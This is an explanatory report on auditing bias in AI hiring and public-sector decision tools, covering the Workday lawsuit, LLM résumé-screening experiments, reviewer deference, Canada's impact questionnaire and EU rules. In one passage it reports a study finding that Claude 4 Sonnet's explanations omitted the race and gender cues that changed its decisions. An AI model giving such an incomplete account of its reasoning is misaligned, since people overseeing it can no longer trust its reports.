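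Workday opposed that request on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the existing age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a summary of the two filings, gives 9 March 2027 as the hearing date. The court has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

Workday argues that the proposed classes group together millions of people who applied for thousands of openings at hundreds of employers. The plaintiffs object to three features. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says two companies built the features with different data, and each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. It describes itself as a software vendor that made none of the hiring decisions.

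This argument has some merit, because the pymetrics results show that a vendor's models can treat a group well in one job and badly in another. A single average for all customers may therefore not be accurate for any of them. But the same reasoning counts against the pooled audits that New York accepts. If employers' settings differ too much for their applicants to sue together, an employer should not be able to rely on an audit based mostly on other employers' applicants.

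The filings contain details that an audit under Local Law 144 could leave out. Of the employers named in the plaintiffs' declarations, 112 had turned on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not. This matters because a feature that was off cannot have rejected anyone, and applicants could not have known which employers had turned one on. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened most of the 15,000 people who joined the age claim.

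Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcome, rejection or silence, from employers with the feature and employers without it. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because most applications for any job fail and people who join such a lawsuit have usually had many rejections. If employers without the feature reject 95 of 100 older applicants and employers with it reject 98, nearly everyone in the lawsuit will report the same outcome from both. A better test would compare the pass rates of older and younger applicants at the same employer before and after it turned the feature on.

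A court can order a company to hand over the records for such a test, whereas Bommasani and colleagues relied on pymetrics to volunteer its data, and they fear that their findings may discourage other vendors from doing the same. A lawsuit can also cover age and disability, which the city's audits omit, and applicants can sue even while federal agencies retreat from disparate impact. But a company cannot hand over records that nobody kept. Workday says the data it handed over contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections. To measure an age gap, the plaintiffs would have to get applicants' ages elsewhere, such as from the employers or the applicants themselves, and match them to the scores.

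## Language models that screen job applicants, and the people who review them

Pymetrics built its hiring models for particular clients, but employers can now give résumés to a general-purpose language model and ask it whom to interview. The model's developer does not know about the vacancy, the employer did not choose the training data, and a sentence added to the instructions can change which applicants the model recommends.

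The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they do not reject applicants without human review. But in the university's own experiment, reviewers largely adopted the racial preferences of the AI they were supposed to check.

### Duties of the provider and the deployer

In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) divide responsibility according to what each party can know. The provider makes a model available to others, and a deployer builds it into an application. Deployers therefore include both firms that sell screening software and employers that write their own prompts.

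Raman and colleagues would not require the provider to remove all bias from the model, because researchers do not yet understand how a general model's biases carry over into particular uses, and removing them can also remove useful abilities. For example, a model that cannot produce racist language may be no help in finding the clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from a home. They want providers to invest in research on which biases survive later training, and to disclose who uses their models and for what. Outsiders need that information to check whether a shared model repeatedly turns down the same people, as may have happened with pymetrics.

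Deployers are closer to the people affected. Raman and colleagues want them to disclose what they use the model for and how it uses personal data, to collect information about users' social groups under privacy safeguards, and to test the system before and after launch. They recommend using both real and invented test data, and both internal and external testers, because each combination finds different problems.

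They set no required result, such as an impact ratio of 0.8, because the right standard depends on a use that nobody knows in advance. This reasoning applies better to the provider than to the employer. A hospital that screens nurses knows what it is using the model for, so it could decide before launch how large a disparity it will accept. Without such a limit, it could run every test and ignore a bad result, as New York's hiring law allows.

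### What a question-answering benchmark measures

AI companies often test their models with the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). Anthropic, for example, included it among the bias evaluations in a June 2026 model report. Each question is about two people who differ in a characteristic such as age, race or religion, according to *BBQ*, a guide from the Qatar Computing Research Institute.

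The model reads a short scene, for instance about a grandfather and his grandson, and then has to say who was not comfortable using the phone. It can answer "the grandfather", "the grandson" or "can't be determined". The ambiguous version gives no clue, so "can't be determined" is correct. Another version includes the missing fact, and the model should then name the right person, whether or not he fits the stereotype. The tester counts the correct answers.

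The UK AI Security Institute's *BBQ* page reports that GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 76.6% of 3,680 questions correctly when the UK government ran the test in July 2025. The accuracy score doesn't show how many of the roughly 860 wrong answers followed a stereotype, how many reversed one, and how many were "can't be determined" when the scene contained the answer.

A high score means that the model rarely fills a gap in a text with a stereotype and can accept a plain fact that contradicts one. That is useful, but recruiters need a screening model to choose between applicants who all look plausible, usually with no answer key. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sorokovikova and colleagues found in 2025 that bias was negligible in a model's benchmark answers but pronounced in its advice on what salary to ask for.

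### How a paired-application test works

A test with paired applications resembles hiring more closely. Researchers used such tests on employers long before language models existed, as Kline and colleagues did with their 83,000 fictitious applications. Gao, Jiang and Yan gave the same kind of test to fourteen models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026).

Researchers took 6,006 real American job adverts and invented four pairs of candidates for each. Both candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The researchers told a language model to act as a hiring manager and assess each candidate separately, answering yes or no to a phone interview.

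In most pairs, both candidates get the same answer, and only the other pairs affect the gap in callback rates. GPT-3.5, from 2023, recommended only the white candidate for a callback in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The gap is therefore (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names.

A small overall gap can hide many changed decisions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total, but its overall gap was only three points in favour of Black names. That implies about 2,180 pairs in which only the Black candidate got an interview and 1,460 in which only the white candidate did. If the two counts had been equal, the gap would have been zero, even though thousands of decisions still depended on a name.

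A good result on the paired test shows that, for these jobs and this prompt, the names do not favour either group on average. The test does not measure the effect of real differences between the groups' résumés. Suppose a model rejects everyone who has taken a career break and accepts half of the other applicants. If 30% of women and 5% of men have taken a break, the model accepts 35% of women and 47.5% of men, an impact ratio of 0.74. Swapping the names never changes a decision, so the model passes the test. To find the disparity, the employer has to calculate selection rates for its actual applicants.

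### Realistic details bring out a gap

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, started with tests that models already passed. They changed the names on 111 real résumés from people in information technology to signal race and gender, and told the models not to discriminate, using four different wordings. In this simple setting, the average differences in interview rates across the four wordings were close to zero.

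The researchers then added details an employer might put in its prompt: the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) chose Black candidates for interview 6 to 9 percentage points more often than otherwise identical white candidates. For Mistral Small 24B, which anyone can download, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. The largest average gap in the study was 12 points, and some individual wordings produced gaps of up to 15.

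Every gap favoured Black candidates over white ones or women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. The researchers suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but they remained about as large after it was deleted. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but it returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

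An instruction to accept only the best candidates can also make a small gap between groups matter more under the four-fifths rule. Interview rates of 60% and 49% pass the rule, with a ratio of 0.82, but rates of 12% and 8% fail it, with a ratio of 0.67, although the gap is only four points.

Every prompt already included an instruction against bias, but the bias remained. The models' explanations did not reveal it. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's race or gender changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. Removing names may not be enough either. The models favoured anonymous candidates who belonged to an alumni group of Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over candidates from Georgetown or Emory. A college can also signal other things, such as prestige, but the remedy that reduced the racial gap for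 names also reduced the gap between these colleges.

That remedy was to edit the model's internal calculations. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and used the difference between the averages to define a direction, u. For any activations v, the product ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far they lie along that direction. The researchers moved them to b, the midpoint between the two groups:

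v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Suppose the groups' averages along u are 3 and 1, so b is 2. The edit lowers a résumé at 2.8 by 0.8 and raises one at 1.1 by 0.9. Both end up at 2, and the rest of their activations stay the same. The researchers did the same for gender.

The edit usually reduced the gaps to less than one point, and always to less than 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, depending on the model. The edit requires access to a model's activations, so the researchers could apply it only to downloadable models. An employer that rents a commercial model has no such access, so only the provider can apply the most effective remedy in the study. This is a good reason to expect providers to do more than research and disclosure, even if they cannot know every use of their models.

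Karvonen and Marks note that their prompts still lacked detailed job descriptions. Their study shows that a model can pass a simple test and fail a more realistic one, but the gap could be quite different at a particular employer.

### Conflicting results in 2026

Gao and colleagues also found that newer models tend to favour Black and female names, although the gaps are smaller. The table gives the gaps in callback rates, in percentage points, for five of the models they tested. A positive number means the model favoured white or male names.

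| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

No model from 2024 or later significantly favoured white or male names. The largest gender gap was 5.8 points in favour of women, for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant racial or gender gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first reversed the old bias and then moved the models towards neutrality. That is plausible, but only one of the fourteen models, GPT-3.5, dates from before 2024, so the evidence for a reversal depends heavily on it. The researchers also switched off reasoning in the GPT-5 model and allowed only one-word answers. Employers may use it differently, and Karvonen and Marks found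 that both reasoning and selectivity can change the result.

Keita and colleagues found the opposite gender gap when they asked about pay. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six ethnic groups, with identical qualifications. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. The average estimate was between 1% and 2.8% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role.

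Names explain only part of that gap. The male versions also used words such as "technical lead", while the female versions used words such as "people manager". In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, the researchers varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. With the same wording, a male identity still raised the estimate in three of the four models when they acted as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they acted as the senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it made up between a third and three fifths of the gap. The rest came from the wording, which a recruiter might reasonably consider.

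The findings on callbacks and pay can both be correct. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested older models and found that they were more likely to hire women but offered them lower pay. An employer that checked only its interview list would miss the pay gap.

The wording of a job advert can also affect how models score applicants. In an experiment with six downloadable models, reported in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), adverts that stressed assertive qualities lowered scores for women, and adverts with wording that hinted at exclusion lowered scores for candidates who were not white. The effect came mainly from labels that explicitly stated the candidate's group. Most résumés have no such labels, so the effect may be weaker in practice. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, suggests that the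 direction of gender bias depends on the task and on gendered language in the job description. It cites earlier work in which seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry.

GPT-4o mini, which appears in several of these tests, got 77% on the benchmark, favoured Black names by 0.6 points in Gao and colleagues' test, and gave men salary estimates $899 higher on average in Keita and colleagues' study. Nobody could have predicted any of these results from the other two. An employer therefore has to test its own model with its own prompt, on every output it uses, and repeat the test when any of these changes. The newest model Gao and colleagues tested came out in April 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since.

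### People who follow the recommendation

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether reviewers correct a biased recommendation. They recruited American participants online and analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 of them. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were equally qualified men who were both Black, both Hispanic or both Asian. The fifth was unqualified, so anyone who rejected that candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

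Participants made their first decision without AI. In the next three rounds, in random order, they saw recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers simulated the AI to control its bias, and based the moderate level on how three real language models had ranked résumés. The jobs ranged from housekeeper to computer systems analyst, and the researchers divided them into high and low status by pay. The table gives the share of decisions that favoured white candidates.

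| AI's bias | AI, high status | People, high status | AI, low status | People, low status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate, for white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate, against white candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe, for white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe, against white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

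With moderate bias, the participants' rates did not differ significantly from the AI's. When the bias was severe, participants resisted somewhat but still went along with it in about 85% to 90% of decisions.

Participants who saw no difference between the equally qualified candidates had little reason to reject the AI's suggestion, and the AI never recommended the unqualified man. The experiment therefore does not show that people would accept a plainly worse candidate. But a preference for one group affects close decisions most, and a reviewer cannot recognise the pattern from one vacancy. Someone would need to compare the recommendations for about 30 vacancies to tell a moderate bias of 74% from an even split with reasonable confidence.

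The participants were not professional recruiters, although hiring experience made no detectable difference. They may have been more careful than average, because the researchers discarded the 15% of decisions in which someone chose the unqualified candidate. All the candidates were men, so the experiment provides no evidence about gender.

Distrust of the AI gave people limited protection against its bias. Among those who called the recommendations poor, severe bias against white candidates for high-status jobs still reduced the chance of a mostly white selection by 45 percentage points. People who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4 points on average when a severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49 points when it went against them. This is worrying because the gaps in most recent models favour Black candidates, so in well-paid jobs they go against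 the stereotype that reviewers seem readiest to notice.

Taking an implicit association test first, which uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations, was associated with less stereotyped choices between high-status and low-status jobs, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The researchers also did not report a significant link between the order of the tasks and how closely people followed the AI. This evidence is weaker than the claim in the University of Washington's article that bias fell by 13% when participants took the test first. It gives employers little basis for relying on such a test to make their reviewers more independent.

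### A public employment agency in Barcelona

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) traces recommendations through Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, using about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each linking a candidate to a vacancy. The agency used TalentClue, a commercial platform for searching and filtering candidates. There is no evidence that the platform used a language model, but the agency relied on the same safeguard, a person who chose the shortlist.

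An employer sent in a vacancy, and the agency assigned it to an analyst. The analyst turned the requirements into search terms, ran the search and chose a shortlist from the profiles it returned. The employer made the final decision. TalentClue did not disclose how it matched or ranked candidates, and its filters included age and sex.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, so their hiring rate was about 0.93 of men's. This figure is reassuring but uncertain, because the agency did not systematically collect results from employers after sending them a shortlist. The shortlists were less balanced between women and men than the hires were.

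| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| €15,000 to €24,000 a year | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Above €24,000 a year | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |

There was no significant gap for jobs paying less than €15,000. In real estate and architecture, women were 27% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. In healthcare, where women were already a majority, their share rose. The disparity in some sectors therefore grew when a person made the choice.

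This does not prove that the analysts discriminated. The data did not include candidates' qualifications, skills or experience, and 24% of the records did not give the candidate's gender. Galdón-Clavell could not separate the effects of the applicants, the platform and the analysts. The dataset also contained nobody aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset.

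The gender gap in shortlisting narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Overall shortlisting rates fell by half, from about 18% to 9%, which alone would have reduced the gap to about 3.3 points. The further fall suggests a real change in the relative rates for men and women, but these figures don't show what caused it.

The agency could not have investigated the cause either, because it kept no record of the analysts' search terms and filters, the profiles that the platform left out, or the reasons for rejecting candidates. Galdón-Clavell recommends recording these decisions and monitoring results continuously. She has a commercial interest in that advice, as with her Latin American audits, but the missing records are a serious problem whoever does the monitoring.

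### Testing whether review reduces harm

According to Galdón-Clavell, the EU's AI Act classes hiring systems as high-risk and requires human oversight of them by 2 December 2027, a deadline that lawmakers have extended. Employers can easily document that they have a reviewer, but they need evidence about what happens to applicants to show that the reviewer reduces harm.

The rate at which reviewers overrule the model is a poor measure. Suppose a model recommends 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 equally qualified applicants from group B. In both cases below, reviewers overrule 20 of its 200 decisions.

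| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 60 | 40 | 0.67 |
| Reviewers overrule at random | 58 | 42 | 0.72 |
| Reviewers correct the disparity | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |

The override rate is 10% in both cases, but random overrides remove only a fifth of the gap. If reviewers see only the applicants the model recommended, they cannot help the applicants from group B it rejected. They need to see at least a random sample of the rejections, without knowing what the model recommended.

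An employer should record the model's recommendation for every applicant, including those who never reach a reviewer, along with any reviewer's decision and the reason for it. It can then compare selection rates by group before and after review. The comparison shows whether reviewers narrow a gap between groups, but not whether they choose better applicants.

To test that, the employer can add fictitious applications to the reviewers' normal work and attach some recommendations it knows are wrong. The test should include biases in both directions, since Wilson and colleagues' participants resisted some much more than others. The employer can also withhold the AI's recommendations for randomly chosen vacancies to see whether the model and reviewer together treat applicants more evenly than the reviewer alone. This is a form of A/B testing, which Raman and colleagues list among the evaluations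 after launch.

Until an employer has tested how often reviewers correct the model's wrongful rejections, it should estimate the harm as if the model decided alone. If reviewers in a test restore eight of every 100 qualified applicants whom the model wrongly rejects, the employer can lower its estimate of wrongful rejections by 8%, then add any new ones that the reviewers cause.

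## Impact questionnaires and risk matrices

Organisations often estimate a system's harm before running tests like these. A project team fills in a form, and the team's answers produce a score that determines who must approve the system and which safeguards it needs. These scores can rank risks in the wrong order even if the team answers every question honestly.

### How a risk matrix ranks risks

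*Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) describes the usual corporate procedure. Staff list the risks and rate the likelihood and impact of each, often from 1 to 5. They then multiply the two ratings and compare the result with a limit. For example, a company might let a project manager accept any risk that scores up to 10 and send the rest to a committee. A risk of biased refusals with a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 4 scores 12, so it goes to the committee. If the team lowers the likelihood to 2, the score falls to 8 and the manager can accept the risk alone.

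Multiplying the ratings treats them as quantities, although they are only categories. For example, a company might measure probability and severity from 0 to 1, divide each scale into thirds, and number the thirds 1, 2 and 3.

| | Probability | Severity | Score | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.34 | 0.34 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0.116 |
| Risk B | 0.32 | 0.99 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 0.317 |

The company would deal with risk A first, although risk B has 2.7 times the expected harm. Risks with equal scores can differ much more in expected harm. A risk with a probability of 0.001 and a severity of 0.7 also scores 3, but its expected harm is about 1/450 of risk B's. Finer categories reduce these errors but don't eliminate them.

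The team also has to decide what the likelihood refers to. A hiring tool that screens 10,000 people is almost certain to reject somebody wrongly, but the chance that it wrongly rejects a particular applicant may be 4%. On the scale of thirds, an assessor rating the first likelihood could answer 3 and one rating the second could answer 1, and both would be right.

Even with a clear definition, an average can hide harm to a small group, as it did for the bank, and keep a risk from reaching the committee. Suppose 9,500 of the 10,000 applicants belong to a majority and 500 to a minority, and the tool wrongly rejects 190 people from the majority and 200 from the minority. The wrongful rejection rate is 3.9% for all applicants, but 2% for the majority and 40% for the minority. If the company gives a wrongful rejection a severity of 2, the risk scores 1 × 2 = 2 for all applicants and 2 × 2 = 4 for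 the minority. With a limit of 3, the committee hears about the problem only if the team scored the minority separately.

### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's federal government uses a questionnaire that adds points instead of multiplying ratings. Departments must complete it for any automated system that makes or supports an administrative decision, which is one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rules apply to about 97 institutions and cover even systems that only give an officer a score or a summary. So a department cannot avoid them by leaving the final decision to a person, as an employer sometimes can under New York's hiring law. The rules exempt the Canada Revenue Agency, national security systems, experiments that affect no real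 clients, and systems from before April 2020 that departments have not significantly modified.

The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk. Departments answer them at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publish the final result.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
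| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The total is the raw impact score. The system's level depends on this score as a percentage of 169. Level I is up to 25%, Level II is 26% to 50%, Level III is 51% to 75%, and Level IV is 76% and above.

Because the points are added, very severe consequences do not guarantee a high level. A system with the maximum score for both impact and decision scores 60 points, or 36%, which is Level II. It needs about 25 more points from the other four areas to reach Level III, which it might not get if its model is simple and its dataset is tidy.

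The level determines the department's duties. The next table lists some of them from the 2023 text of the secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government has since revised the directive, but according to the current tool's instructions, the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the level.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
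|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside experts who review the system | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a description of the system | Notice and a description of the system |
| Final decision by a person | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with proof of completion |
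| Approval | None | None | Department's top official | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

Some duties apply at every level, including testing for bias before launch, monitoring outcomes and telling people how to challenge a decision.

### How declared safeguards lower the level

A further 41 questions cover safeguards, such as consultation, data quality, appeals and privacy, and are worth up to 77 points. A department that scores at least 80% of these points (62 or more) may deduct 15% from its raw impact score.

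Suppose a system has a raw score of 93, or 55%, which puts it at Level III. It stays there with 61 points for safeguards, but with 62 its score falls to 79.05, or 46.8%, which puts it at Level II. Under the 2023 duties, the department then no longer needs a person to make the final decision or its top official to approve the system. A raw score between 26% and 29% can also fall from Level II to Level I, which requires no peer review or public notice, and one between 76% and 88% can fall from Level IV to Level III.

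The deduction doesn't depend on whether a safeguard addresses the system's main risk, though a lower score can be reasonable because good safeguards make a system less dangerous. A department can earn points for protecting personal data and use them to offset a risk of unfair refusals. It can also earn points for having a process, before anyone knows how well that process works. The secretariat tells departments to be ready to provide documents as evidence if asked, which is a fairly weak check.

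The rule for unknown answers is harder to defend. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for safeguards, because a department gets no credit for a measure it cannot confirm, but it can understate risks. If the department with 93 points did not know the answers to questions that contributed 10 of them, its score would be 83, or 49%, and the system would be at Level II even without safeguards. A department that has investigated its system less can therefore have fewer duties. Giving unknown risks the highest score would give departments a reason to find the answers.

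### What completed assessments contain

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives a raw score of 30 to a machine-learning system that helps staff prioritise Employment Insurance claims. This placed the system at Level I, so the department did not need a peer review or a public notice. The department probably used an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's tool, with 51 risk questions and a maximum raw score of 126. If so, the system scored 24%, and about three more points would have put it at Level II. Nothing suggests that the department adjusted its answers, but three points out of 126 is a small margin for a questionnaire that relies on judgement.

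Outsiders often cannot judge whether the answers in an impact questionnaire are right. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined the assessment of a tool that reads and evaluates employee reviews. Staff had to answer yes or no to questions such as whether the stakes of the decision were very high, and they could not explain their answers, so readers learned very little about how the tool might go wrong.

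*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study, and examines a system that Canada's immigration department uses to sort visitor visa applications from abroad. It compares the department's assessment of the system with what applicants wrote on Reddit. Only nine of the assessment's 65 risk questions ask for a longer written explanation. The department rated the system Level II and described its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". It argued that the model can only approve an applicant's eligibility and that officers make every refusal.

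That is a safeguard, but a model that never refuses anyone can still disadvantage a group. Suppose 90 of 100 applicants from each of two countries qualify for a visa. The model immediately approves 60 of the qualified applicants from country A and 20 from country B. Officers then review everyone else and refuse one in five of those who qualify.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 90 | 90 |
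| Approved by the model | 60 | 20 |
| Qualified applicants reviewed by officers | 30 | 70 |
| Wrongly refused by officers | 6 | 14 |

Applicants from country B face more than twice as many wrongful refusals, although the model made no mistakes and the officers treated both countries alike. The department says officers do not see the model's analysis, but an officer who has to assess someone's eligibility could infer that the model did not approve it.

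The department reported that it had tested for bias and kept records of overrides, but Das and colleagues found that many of the underlying documents were not public. Canada's National Research Council, which reviewed the system, praised its documentation and its use of a decision tree, a type of model whose rules people can read. The reviewers mainly examined the modelling, so their approval provides little evidence about how officers treat the applications the model leaves to them.

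On Reddit, applicants described delay as a harm in itself. One said the official processing time had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. Another wanted her parents with her for the birth of her child, but was afraid to apply again after a refusal. These accounts cannot show that the sorting system caused the delays, and people with problems are more likely to post. Only about 5% of the roughly 3,200 posts the researchers collected were specifically about these visas. But the department could measure the delays that applicants describe by checking how much longer people wait if the model does not approve them, and whether the wait differs by nationality.

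It is also hard to know how many systems should have an assessment. Departments had published 22 assessments by 2024, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), which interviewed Canadian officials. In November 2025 the government published a register of 409 AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that 86% of the registered systems were for internal use. Many probably play no part in administrative decisions, so the difference between the two totals does not prove widespread non-compliance.

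### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes similar duties on companies as well as governments. Its strictest general requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement.

Article 9 requires the provider of such a system to manage the system's risks throughout its life. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, estimate them, and reduce them until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It must also test the system against measures and thresholds it has chosen in advance. The Act does not set a maximum acceptable disparity or prohibit estimating risk with a matrix.

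Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for gaps and for biases likely to cause discrimination, especially where the system's output influences its future input, as in the Chilean child-welfare model. They must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. The vendor of the American hospital algorithm would therefore have had to state that it used cost to represent illness, but not necessarily to compare its scores with blood tests.

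Article 27 applies to the deployer. Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use most kinds of high-risk system. Organisations that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must do the same. They must all describe how and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm could follow, how people will oversee the system and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then notify a regulator of the results.

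An ordinary private employer does not have to do this for its hiring software, although a public employment agency like Barcelona's would. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider. That saves work, but the same software can do more harm in one place than in another, as the pymetrics results showed for different jobs. The Government of the Netherlands (2024), reporting on pilots of its own fundamental-rights assessment, recommended that municipalities using the same algorithms coordinate their assessments. They could share the technical analysis and still measure the results for their own residents.

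None of these three duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices. It also extended the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. This could help organisations that have no results broken down by ethnicity or disability because they were reluctant to collect such data.

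### NIST and ISO

Many organisations also follow voluntary frameworks, such as the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. Under this framework, an organisation assigns responsibility (govern), describes the system and the people it affects (map), measures the risks (measure), and then decides what to do about them (manage). NIST lets each organisation choose its own measures and decide how much risk is acceptable. Both a hospital and a bank can therefore use the framework, but two organisations can also follow it and reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

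ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI. Independent auditors can certify that an organisation meets the requirements. The organisation must assess risks and consider how its AI systems affect people, but the certificate doesn't cover the error rates of a particular system. A police force could qualify by recording and regularly reviewing its choice of face-matching threshold, even if that threshold gives far more false results for Black women.

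Certification has some value because poor management makes errors harder to find and correct, but a buyer cannot infer from a certificate that a system's errors are rare or evenly distributed. Buyers should therefore also ask for the system's results.

### US federal policy and Colorado's law

American companies now face less federal pressure to look for unequal results. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It told agencies to give low priority to enforcing the relevant laws and regulations. The EEOC then moved to close its pending disparate-impact complaints, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

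Workers can still sue over disparate impact, as the plaintiffs in the Workday case are doing, because Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. But a company that estimates its legal risk by the chance of a federal investigation will now get a lower figure, even though the harm to applicants is the same. If the company's form scores legal risk but not harm to people, it would record the lower figure as an improvement.

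Murphy and Matthews argue that organisations need more objective risk assessments because a July 2025 executive order requires language models bought by federal agencies to be free from ideological bias. Their conclusion goes beyond the order, which covers what the models produce and sets no standard for how companies score risks.

A 2024 Colorado act would have required organisations that used AI for important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and lending to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to complete impact assessments every year. Following the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 would have given them some legal protection. Legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026, then replaced the act in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law, due to start in January 2027, is narrower and relies mainly on notices, explanations and human review.

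### Why internal scores may be too low

According to Murphy and Matthews, people systematically underestimate risks. They cite research on optimism, which leads people to expect good outcomes for themselves, and on anchoring, which keeps people's estimates close to the first number they hear. If a manager opens a meeting by calling a system "probably a 2", colleagues may settle on 2 or 3 even after seeing evidence for 5.

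Most of this research comes from general psychology, and not all of it suggests that scores will be too low. An anchor of 5, for example, would raise the score. Murphy and Matthews also mention that people overweight recent or memorable events, which could make a team exaggerate a risk that has just been in the news. Of the mental habits they list, only optimism clearly predicts scores that are too low.

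Incentives may be a better explanation. A high score can delay a launch or require expensive controls, and the people who choose the score often have a deadline to meet. Even an honest team that can't decide between a likelihood of 2 and 3 has a reason to choose 2, and if many teams do this, scores across the company will be too low. Murphy and Matthews also cite research on industrial accidents in which organisations gradually got used to breaches of their safety standards. An AI team could do the same by launching with one unresolved problem after another, though research on accidents cannot show how often AI teams do this.

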